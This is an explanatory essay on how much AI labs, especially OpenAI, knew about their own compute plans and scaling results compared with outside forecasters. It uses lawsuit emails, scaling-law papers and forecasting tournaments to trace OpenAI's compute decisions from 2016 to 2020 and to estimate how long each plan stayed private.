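# What AI labs knew about their scaling plans and what outside forecasters did not

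## What is the information gap, and why could it affect forecasts?

In the summer of 2022, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting study, were predicting how well language models would score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Meanwhile, OpenAI was finishing GPT-4. The model completed its training that August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, but the public didn't see it until March 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later showed that language models scored much higher than the participants had expected.

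The information gap is the difference between what people inside a lab know about its results, budgets and plans and what outsiders can know at the same date. The information lag is the time between a fact becoming known inside the lab and becoming public, which for GPT-4 was about seven months. An insider is anyone who works for a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) or has received confidential information from one. Insiders therefore include the outside experts OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 to probe GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. There were eventually more than 50, and some may have been using the model while the tournament was still running. An outside forecaster is anyone who forecast from public information alone. An underprediction is a forecast that puts a capability later, or a score lower, than it turned out to be.

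### Compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds it text, mostly from the internet, has it predict each next word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. In a second stage, called fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model further to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

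Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen thought this figure surprisingly modest.

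To measure what a trained model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams written for people. Researchers use such tests partly because conversation is a poor guide to what a model can do. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it wrote that the model and its predecessor could seem much alike in casual conversation, and that the difference appeared on harder tasks. Forecasters like benchmarks because anyone can check the answer afterwards. But someone has to run the test and publish the score, and forecasters can also misjudge whether that will happen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people guessed too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark,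 partly because they expected labs to be more reluctant to report improvements on it than they were.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or amount of data. Each time the developer multiplies the compute by some fixed factor, the error falls by about the same proportion. A lab can therefore train a few small, cheap models, fit the curve, and estimate a large model's error before paying to train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, measuring error on a private collection of its own code, and the finished model's error was close to the prediction.

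The curve gives only a model's error in predicting text, which limits its use in forecasting. Most people want to know what the model can do, such as whether it can solve an algebra problem. In 2020, Branwen asked what abilities a further 30% cut in GPT-3's error would bring, and said he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

Still, models had been getting better with more compute, and this pattern has held up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, an analysis from February 2026, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of proprietary technique. It attributes 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to higher training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold among the leading models in its data. Company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences across all models, and technique matters more away from the frontier, where it lets a developer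 reach a given level of performance with much less compute. Forecasters in 2021 did not have this estimate. But if it is even roughly right, someone who knows how much compute a lab will buy can predict a good deal about how its next model will perform, and labs keep their purchases private.

### Who the outside forecasters are

Surveyed researchers are the largest group. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Such researchers know the technical literature well, but most have no record as forecasters, and they answer a questionnaire only once. Some are not outsiders, because lab employees also publish at these conferences. The respondents whom AI Impacts thanks by name include Julian Schrittwieser,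 then at DeepMind, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. A survey average therefore combines answers from a few people who had private information about one company with answers from many who had none.

Superforecasters earned that label by making accurate predictions over short time horizons, mostly on geopolitical questions, and they usually have no special knowledge of AI. The XPT included both superforecasters and experts in the fields its questions covered. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having distinctive claims to knowledge about the future.

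Prediction platforms accept forecasts from anyone. On Metaculus people compete for accuracy, and on Polymarket and Kalshi they bet money. An anonymous bettor may be an insider. The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and that four of them made over $13,000 in total after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. These could have been lucky guesses, so the trades alone are not proof of insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI has since dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. If insiders bet on any scale, a market price no longer cleanly measures what outsiders believed.

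The last group is independent analysts who build explicit models of AI progress from data on compute, spending and benchmark scores. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay on outside researchers' access to the labs' systems, names Epoch, METR and the AI Futures Project among those who track and forecast capabilities. These analysts look for the labs' inputs, and a secret budget hurts them because they have to estimate the missing figure.

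### Four things a lab can know first

Labs learn the results of their own experiments before anyone else does. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. He writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and that knowing them would have been useful for predicting progress. He offers no source, though he talks to lab staff a great deal. Failed experiments can be just as informative. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew well ahead of others that one way of scaling up reinforcement learning (training a model through trial and reward) would not by itself bring massive gains.

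A lab may also have a finished model that it has not released. GPT-4 is the standard example. Another is o1, OpenAI's first model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Shlegeris says the company kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023 to its release in September 2024. People with access to an unreleased model can run a benchmark and see the score, while outsiders have to estimate it.

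Labs also know their own budgets and hardware orders. These are weaker evidence than a finished model, because a lab can cancel them, but they reach further ahead. A lab that has ordered the chips for a run two years off knows something about models that do not yet exist. An outsider can work out what is affordable in principle. In 2020, Branwen estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of processors and perhaps $10–100 million, but he could not look up whether anyone had decided to pay for one. Labs may withhold these numbers even after a model is finished. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no model size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety.

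Employees do not see all of this, because labs keep some projects from their own staff, and employees have to wait like everyone else for news of other companies' models. Shlegeris guesses that joining a frontier lab would currently be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He is measuring usefulness for safety work, not forecasting accuracy. The gap is presumably wider for a typical survey respondent, since Shlegeris is a well-connected researcher who hears plenty of gossip. He also notes that ChatGPT's reception surprised even the people who built it.

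The fourth item, unlike the others, is a conviction. Before the evidence was in, some people at OpenAI were sure that scaling would work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, said that the ideas already existed and that, besides data and compute, the field had lacked conviction, which he called "the missing piece". Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said that he and a group of colleagues were among the first to recognise the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. These are recollections by people who turned out to be right, and interviewers seldom seek out people who were equally sure of something that failed.

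OpenAI could have announced this conviction, but outsiders would have learned only what some employees believed. Nobody, including the employees, knew whether scaling would continue to work. Outsiders would still have had to decide whether to share the belief, based on much the same published evidence as before. In that respect, a conviction differs from a benchmark score or an invoice for chips, which a lab can hand over.

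Branwen argued that rivals were in this position. Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3, and in his view they did not build it because they did not believe in it. In late October 2020, five months after OpenAI published its results, he observed that no other model had come near GPT-3 in size. This is some evidence for his view, but five months is a short time to plan and train such a model, and, as he said, something might have been under way in private.

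Outside forecasters could have used the fact that a lab's leaders believed in scaling strongly enough to spend a fortune on it, even if they thought the leaders were wrong. This fact belongs in the same category as the lab's budget, because it is information about what the lab will do.

### Two explanations of the same error

There are two rival explanations of why outsiders underpredicted. One is that they lacked facts, and would have forecast well if they had known about the labs' results, unreleased models and budgets. The other is that they had enough facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

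The error in a forecast is not enough to tell whether the forecaster lacked information or misjudged the effect of compute. Suppose that a benchmark score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in compute, and that a lab secretly plans a hundredfold increase. One forecaster understands the relationship perfectly but assumes a tenfold increase, and so predicts a gain of ten points. Another has seen the plan but expects diminishing returns, and also predicts ten. The true gain is twenty, so both forecasts are ten points too low, although only the first forecaster didn't know the plan.

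Forecasters often make both mistakes together. Branwen admits that GPT-3 surprised him in two ways. He had expected about 100 billion parameters, but it had 175 billion, a figure OpenAI did not disclose until the announcement. He had also misread public information. Although he had read the scaling papers, he concluded from the large models other companies had published that the scaling curves were starting to bend.

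Researchers were already familiar in the summer of 2022 with the general idea that compute drives AI progress. AI Impacts asked its respondents to imagine that the price of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 over some past period instead of 20, and their median answer was that AI would have made 60% less progress. The median reduction was 50% for halving the progress in algorithms and 35% for halving the funding, though the cuts differ in size, so the ranking should not be taken too seriously. But a person can know that cheap hardware drove past progress without knowing how much of it OpenAI is about to buy, so these answers fit either explanation.

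Missing information also only partly excuses a wrong forecast. Someone who does not know a lab's budget can still allow for a large one, and should give a wide range. If the hidden facts are as likely to be disappointing as impressive, forecasts should miss in both directions. Epoch AI found misses in both directions in one set of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was 88% against an actual 81%, while forecasters guessed too low on Cybench. A run of forecasts that are all too low needs a further explanation. Perhaps the forecasters gave too little weight to large budgets. Or a single hidden decision to spend heavily may have made many forecasts too low at once, in which case five underpredictions are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

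Whether outsiders lacked facts or reasoned badly matters because disclosure would fix only the first problem. If they lacked facts, labs could improve public forecasts by publishing their compute, plans and unreleased results, and a government could reasonably weigh that benefit against the competition and safety concerns that OpenAI gave as reasons for its silence. If they reasoned badly, the same disclosure would harm the labs just as much and improve forecasts little. For example, a forecaster who is sure that progress is about to level off will usually conclude that a lab ordering a hundred times more hardware is wasting its money.

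## What did OpenAI decide about compute between 2016 and 2020, and who knew?

In early 2016, Ilya Sutskever thought good ideas mattered more to OpenAI than large computers. By the end of 2018, OpenAI had asked Microsoft for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, planned a massive data centre and started looking for investors. Outsiders knew little of this at the time, but they can now follow it, often to the day, because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who left in 2018, later sued OpenAI for becoming a for-profit business.

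The documents came out in stages. OpenAI published a few emails in March 2024 in response to Elon Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2024) and a longer set that December (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these online, along with emails from the court filings. Internal Microsoft emails came out during the trial in spring 2026, and a jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026).

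OpenAI and Musk each chose documents that helped their own case. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* explains that OpenAI wanted to show Musk had himself favoured a for-profit company. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, calls Musk's exhibits a partial record selected to support his claims. The dispute was about control and money, so neither side had much reason to mislead anyone about the number of chips. But OpenAI's defence rested partly on having needed enormous sums early, so the emails are more trustworthy than the commentary OpenAI wrote around them in 2024.

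### From ideas to hardware

On 19 February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build human-level AI because the field lacked key ideas. Computers might also be too slow, he wrote, but there was no way to tell. He said that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of linked computers were well worth having but "play a less important role".

Sixteen months later, Sutskever's emphasis had changed. In an update to Musk on 12 June 2017, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He wrote that having many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) used to let a lab run more experiments at once but not run a single large experiment any faster, so university groups could compete with Google. By 2017, engineers had learned to link hundreds of GPUs, and a lab could run an experiment a hundred times larger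 than one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

Sutskever wrote again on 12 July, under the heading "The business of building AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He had noticed that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training takes longer, researchers lose track of what they are doing, and if it takes less, they use a bigger model. A lab's hardware therefore limits which breakthroughs it can make. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough machines,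 much as physicists need a large enough particle accelerator.

The email made some bold predictions about what AI would soon do and included a budget. Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, though he believed AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. He also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. The next day Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs.

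A reader of this email who took its plan seriously had good reason to expect a training run of about GPT-3's size by 2020. A good GPU of 2017 could perform very roughly ten trillion ordinary operations per second, so 5,000 of them would deliver about 50 petaflop/s at best. A ten-day run, at the long end of Sutskever's range, would come to 500 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took 3,640, about seven times as much, and the true multiple is larger because real clusters run well below their theoretical speed. But spending that doubled every year would grow eightfold between 2017 and 2020, and faster chips would help make up the rest.

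Much of Sutskever's reasoning rested on work outside OpenAI. He cited a public Facebook paper on training an image model across 256 GPUs. OpenAI's leaders had no inside knowledge of their competitors' resources, so he had to rely on estimates. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000–20,000, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. The cluster he was asking for was about the size of the one he thought DeepMind had rented for that single project.

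OpenAI has since described its 2017 plans as more ambitious than Sutskever did at the time. Its March 2024 post said that OpenAI realised in early 2017 how much compute AGI would take, and that everyone involved understood they would need billions of dollars a year. In emails that summer, Sutskever requested $12 million of equipment and gave a ceiling of $10 billion for the entire project's hardware. The accounts are compatible, because spending that grows exponentially towards $10 billion will eventually pass a billion a year. But the emails are weak evidence that anyone had settled on spending billions a year by then.

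OpenAI's spending later far exceeded even this plan. Brockman testified on 5 May 2026 that the company's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 and that it expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). That is an increase of about 1,700 times, or 2.3 times a year on average for nine years. The 2017 figure is a round number, and it is unclear whether it values discounted cloud time at list price or at what OpenAI paid. The 2026 figure is five times what Sutskever expected all the hardware for AGI to cost, although it presumably also covers running models for customers. Even an outsider who had read his email in 2017 and believed its numbers would have underestimated OpenAI's spending in 2026.

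### Finding the money

OpenAI began with donations and cheap cloud computing. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, OpenAI's deal with Amazon gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Later that month Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs it, told Musk he had negotiated for Microsoft to donate $50 million of computing over three years. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* gives the terms as $60 million of computing for $10 million, a $50 million discount.

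Public statements could also make OpenAI look richer than it was. In 2015, Musk urged the other founders to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless. By OpenAI's count, Musk gave under $45 million in the end, and all the other donors together gave a little over $90 million. Outsiders who took the $1 billion literally would have estimated the early budget at several times its actual size, so missing information could lead them to guess too high as well as too low.

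In June 2017, the same month as Sutskever's update, Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs for the Dota project. In August, Altman told Nadella that the work would need "huge amounts of compute", probably about $300 million at Microsoft's list prices, and that OpenAI could pay for only part of it. That estimate was ten times what Brockman later said OpenAI spent on compute in all of 2017. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal a non-starter.

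Accounts of the outcome differ. Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing, reported by PC Gamer, that Nadella agreed to Musk's request for additional discounted computing. GeekWire reports that Microsoft refused the large Dota request and that OpenAI went to Google instead. GeekWire's version fits the internal emails better, because Microsoft's executives were still arguing about the cost in January 2018. By then OpenAI was seeking a further $35–50 million in credits, and one executive described the numbers as "huge even for Microsoft", according to another PC Gamer report. Nadella may have agreed to something smaller in the meantime.

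OpenAI's leaders had meanwhile begun to think that a non-profit could not raise enough money. On 21 July 2017, Brockman wrote to Musk that from 2018 OpenAI should be a for-profit business combining AI research and hardware. Talks over who would control it collapsed in September, and Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. For a while, the plan to expand had no obvious source of money. Even someone who had read all of OpenAI's files that autumn, including what its leaders hoped to buy, could not have known whether they would ever be able to afford it.

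Brockman set out a larger plan in an email of 31 January 2018. Over the next three years, OpenAI would have to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre that it would probably rebuild several times, and the best software team. The staff would grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. The parts of the email that OpenAI has published give no price for the hardware or the data centre. Six months earlier, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit, but in this email he wrote that it should try its best to remain a non-profit. By March, Microsoft had heard that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. When a lab's private plans change this often, even people who can read them will struggle to predict what it will do.

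Brockman's email also gave little hint of what OpenAI would do with the hardware. He thought the most credible path was self-play, in which programs improve by competing against one another, as OpenAI's Dota bot and AlphaGo had done. OpenAI's leaders decided to spend heavily before they decided to spend on language models. Someone who saw the plan in January 2018 would have known to expect very large training runs, but would probably have expected them to produce better game-playing programs.

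On 17 December 2018, Altman emailed Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language. He was also working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, in addition to its own data centres. OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Altman offered to talk about fundraising and hardware but said he would prefer not to discuss either by email. These subjects matter most for judging OpenAI's plans, so a gap in the emails does not show that no plan existed. Nine days later, Musk replied to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions per year.

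In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns and remained under the non-profit's control. In a deal announced that July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and could add another billion later. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained the right to use OpenAI's technology commercially. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's money made up 85% of what the limited partners had contributed, which implies a total of roughly $1.2 billion, about nine times what the non-profit had raised from donors.

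### What the cloud companies could see

OpenAI rented computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google at various points between 2016 and 2019, and each company would have known roughly how much OpenAI was using. Google was also OpenAI's main competitor. It is unknown whether Google's cloud division told researchers at Google Brain or DeepMind anything about OpenAI's usage, but at least some Google employees had better information about OpenAI's compute than any survey respondent did.

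Microsoft's executives also knew about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm a year before the public announcement. In March 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella about the plans and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of them. Musk did, since he had negotiated over an earlier version. The smaller donors may not have known, in which case Microsoft, a supplier, heard about the plans before some of OpenAI's donors.

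These executives had much of the information outside forecasters lacked, but it didn't persuade them that anything remarkable was coming. According to Sherwood News, Nadella said he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, though he thought it was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's teams or partners. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, did worry that OpenAI would move to Amazon and "land with some big new innovation".

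This is some evidence that seeing a lab's compute requests is not enough to make people expect rapid progress. But the executives were deciding whether to subsidise a customer, and they could have refused to lose money on OpenAI even if they believed in its research. Shum was also largely right, since in January 2018 OpenAI had a good Dota program and was still more than two years away from GPT-3.

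When Microsoft changed its mind in 2019, it knew more than the size of OpenAI's orders. In an email that June, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after looking into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the deal. He later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. Gates had access to the same people but wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. None of them was making a forecast that could be scored, but experienced people with private information evidently still disagreed.

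### How long outsiders waited

Outsiders usually learned of OpenAI's large deals within two years, and often within months, because the companies wanted publicity or had to explain a new legal structure. The amounts of hardware and money that OpenAI's leaders had discussed in private did not become public for seven to nine years, and might never have done so without the lawsuit.

The longest lags in the table below overstate how little outsiders knew. Even without Sutskever's 2017 email, outsiders could tell from OpenAI's May 2020 description of GPT-3 that the company was willing to train very large models. They had known since the July 2019 announcement that OpenAI would receive $1 billion from Microsoft. In late 2019 they did not know what OpenAI would train, or when, but lack of money was no longer a good reason to expect small models.

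Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI may have mattered more to forecasters. The two companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March 2021 but did not disclose it until January 2023, according to GeekWire, so anyone who forecast AI progress from public information in 2022 did not know about it. The deal might not have changed their forecasts much, since they already knew about the first billion, but a private plan like this could have led them to underestimate OpenAI's compute.

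It is harder to tell how long OpenAI had its scaling results before publishing them. Amodei says his group recognised them in 2019 and 2020, and OpenAI published its paper in January 2020. If the group had the main result early in 2019, it could have stayed private for up to a year. The emails OpenAI has published from this period end in December 2018, too early to show when the group found it.

In the table, "inside" is the earliest date by which the documents show that OpenAI's leaders had made, proposed or begun to negotiate the decision. They may have discussed it earlier. Some of the emails listed as public "by December 2024" may have appeared in court filings shortly before OpenAI posted them.

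| Decision or plan | Inside | Public | Information lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted computing from Microsoft | August 2016 | November 2016 (partnership); November 2024 (price) | 3 months; about 8 years 3 months for the price |
| Expansion from 600 to 5,000 GPUs | July 2017 | By December 2024 | Up to 7 years 5 months |
| For-profit arm | July 2017 | March 2019 | 20 months |
| Request to Microsoft for about $300 million of computing | August 2017 | Spring 2026 | More than 8½ years |
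| Custom hardware and a massive data centre | January 2018 | By December 2024 | Up to 6 years 11 months |
| Move from Google's cloud to Microsoft's | December 2018, under negotiation | July 2019 | About 7 months |
| Microsoft's $1 billion investment | June 2019 at the latest | July 2019 | At least 1 month |
| Microsoft's further investment of up to $2 billion | March 2021 | January 2023 | 22 months |

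## What could an outsider have worked out from public sources by 2021?

OpenAI kept its hardware budgets private but published much of its reasoning for wanting the hardware. By the summer of 2020, anyone could read how quickly the largest training runs had grown, how a language model's error falls as compute rises, and what happened when OpenAI tested that relationship on a model ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind. Most of this came from five documents.

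### The public record

The earliest public source was a December 2017 paper from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained versions of leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, roughly doubling the amount each time. In all four fields the error followed a power law, the usual form of a scaling law. Each doubling of the data cut the error by between 5% and 22%, depending on the task. Better model designs lowered the error at every data size but did not make it fall faster as the data grew.

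Hestness and colleagues pointed out that a lab could use such curves to estimate how much compute it would need to reach a given accuracy. A reader in 2017 could therefore learn that the gains from scale were regular enough to forecast. But the experiments varied the amount of data, not the compute directly, and the largest speech model had only 193 million parameters, so they were weak evidence that the pattern would continue for models a thousand times larger.

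OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the compute behind well-known AI results and reported that the amount used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (The original figure, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), was 3.5 months.) The longer text under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives reasons why the growth might continue or stop. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Cost would eventually limit the growth, but Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon.

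Anyone who extended OpenAI's trend line would have been badly wrong. The trend was roughly tenfold a year, so by May 2020 the largest run should have used at least a hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. GPT-3 used only about twice AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Sceptics had forecast the pace of growth better. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) warned two months after OpenAI's post that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. Ben Garfinkel also expected the trend to end soon, according to *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

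The slowdown did not hold back language models, because they had been using so little compute. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook language model from 2019, took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI could therefore use seventy times as much on GPT-3 and still only double what DeepMind had used on AlphaGo Zero, its Go program. The size of the AlphaGo Zero run was arguably the most useful fact in the 2018 post, since it showed that a company had already been willing to train a model at nearly GPT-3's scale.

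The third document was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, which OpenAI published in January 2020. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the error followed power laws in model size, data and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The detailed shape of the network hardly mattered. They wrote that they expected larger models to perform better. They thanked Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts, so a few people outside OpenAI probably knew about the work before it came out.

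The last two appeared within ten days of each other in May 2020. Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, and then *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models on Nvidia V100 GPUs in part of a Microsoft cluster. The power law for compute held for another two orders of magnitude with little or no deviation.

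From both announcements, an outsider could estimate what OpenAI could train next. A V100 performs at most about 125 trillion low-precision operations per second. If all 10,000 GPUs were V100s running at a third of that speed, the efficiency OpenAI had usually assumed in 2018, they could repeat GPT-3's training in about nine days, or train a model with ten times the compute in three months. An outsider could therefore tell that OpenAI's hardware could support a larger training run than GPT-3's, but not whether OpenAI planned one.

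### From compute to error

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Loss is measured in nats, and a model with a loss of *L* nats is as uncertain as if it were choosing among *e*<sup>*L*</sup> equally likely options.

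For models of GPT-3's kind, Branwen took this formula from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The predicted loss is 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C is 3,640, which gives a loss of about 1.73. That is like choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. With 1,000 times the compute, the loss is about 1.24, or three to four equally likely tokens. The loss falls slowly because the exponent is small. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 10%, and a thousand times cuts it by 28%.

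A reader could have done much the same calculation before GPT-3 appeared. Kaplan and colleagues gave the loss as (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, which comes to 1.76 for a run of GPT-3's size. This is within 2% of Branwen's figure, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different training text and Kaplan and colleagues assumed an ideal training set-up. The formula was public in January 2020, but outsiders did not know C, which depended on OpenAI's plans.

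The calculation for a future model is less reliable. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws would eventually conflict. Their recipe for efficient training increased the data only slowly as compute grew, so at some point the predicted loss would be lower than that amount of data could support. They put this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7 nats. GPT-3 was already close to it. Branwen's hypothetical run, with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, would use 36 times as much compute as the upper end of their range. He said that his estimate depended on the curve continuing that far.

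His formula also sets no floor on error, so it implies that enough compute would remove nearly all of it. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers often have several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. Hestness and colleagues had already described such a floor in 2017, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a constant for this irreducible error in the formula OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss. Because his formula omits the floor, the figure of 1.24 is probably too optimistic.

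Part of the public advice was also wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model about five times larger but use only twice the data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper revisited their results and found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. A careful outsider in 2020 would therefore have expected future models to have more parameters than Chinchilla later recommended for the same compute.

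Branwen made a mistake of his own that understated his case. He gave GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it, but his GPT-2 figure was in bits and his GPT-3 figure was in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had reduced it by only about a quarter. If that reduction was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, a further 28% reduction could bring larger gains than he realised.

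### What the formula leaves out

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and GPT-3 soon provided an example. Brown and colleagues tested models on LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Putting several solved examples before each question lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10. Someone who had tested only the small model would have concluded that such examples reduce accuracy. GPT-3 still struggled, however, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The loss formula does not help predict either result.

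In December 2020, Branwen noted that almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities a trillion-parameter model would have. Researchers may have held back out of caution, but as a result there are few forecasts from that time to compare with what happened.

The formula also doesn't predict whether anyone will pay for a larger run. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen tried to estimate when a model would predict text as well as a person. He guessed that a person's loss would be half of GPT-3's, and reaching that would take 2.2 million times as much compute. If the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, one would be that large in about 2027. If developers instead waited for costs to fall, such a run would still cost about $1 billion in 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and he had little evidence for his figure for human performance. But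 the dates differ by eleven years almost entirely because of how much someone is prepared to spend, and OpenAI's leaders knew more about that than he did.

### Two outsiders who used the record

Branwen's main technical claim held up. He wrote in 2020 that going well beyond GPT-3 would be possible and useful, and that he expected runs with 100 to 1,000 times the compute. Labs later built much larger models, which were more capable.

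He was worse at predicting how other companies would react. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and he expected DeepMind to spend another decade or two assembling an artificial brain piece by piece. DeepMind published the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher in December 2021, and Google followed with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in April 2022. An October 2025 editorial note in his essay answered "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build enormous models. He could not have learned from papers on scaling how rival labs would react, and in 2020 the labs may not have known themselves.

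He estimated by eye from OpenAI's graphs that models would master WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. This claim is hard to score because OpenAI has kept GPT-4's size secret.

Daniel Kokotajlo was more specific about dates. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. It is a year-by-year story of what he thought would happen, with larger models, companies selling chatbots and investors rushing into applications that mostly did not work yet. Some of its claims are definite enough to check:

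| Year | Kokotajlo's claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow | Largely right. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began charging for a premium version in early 2023 |
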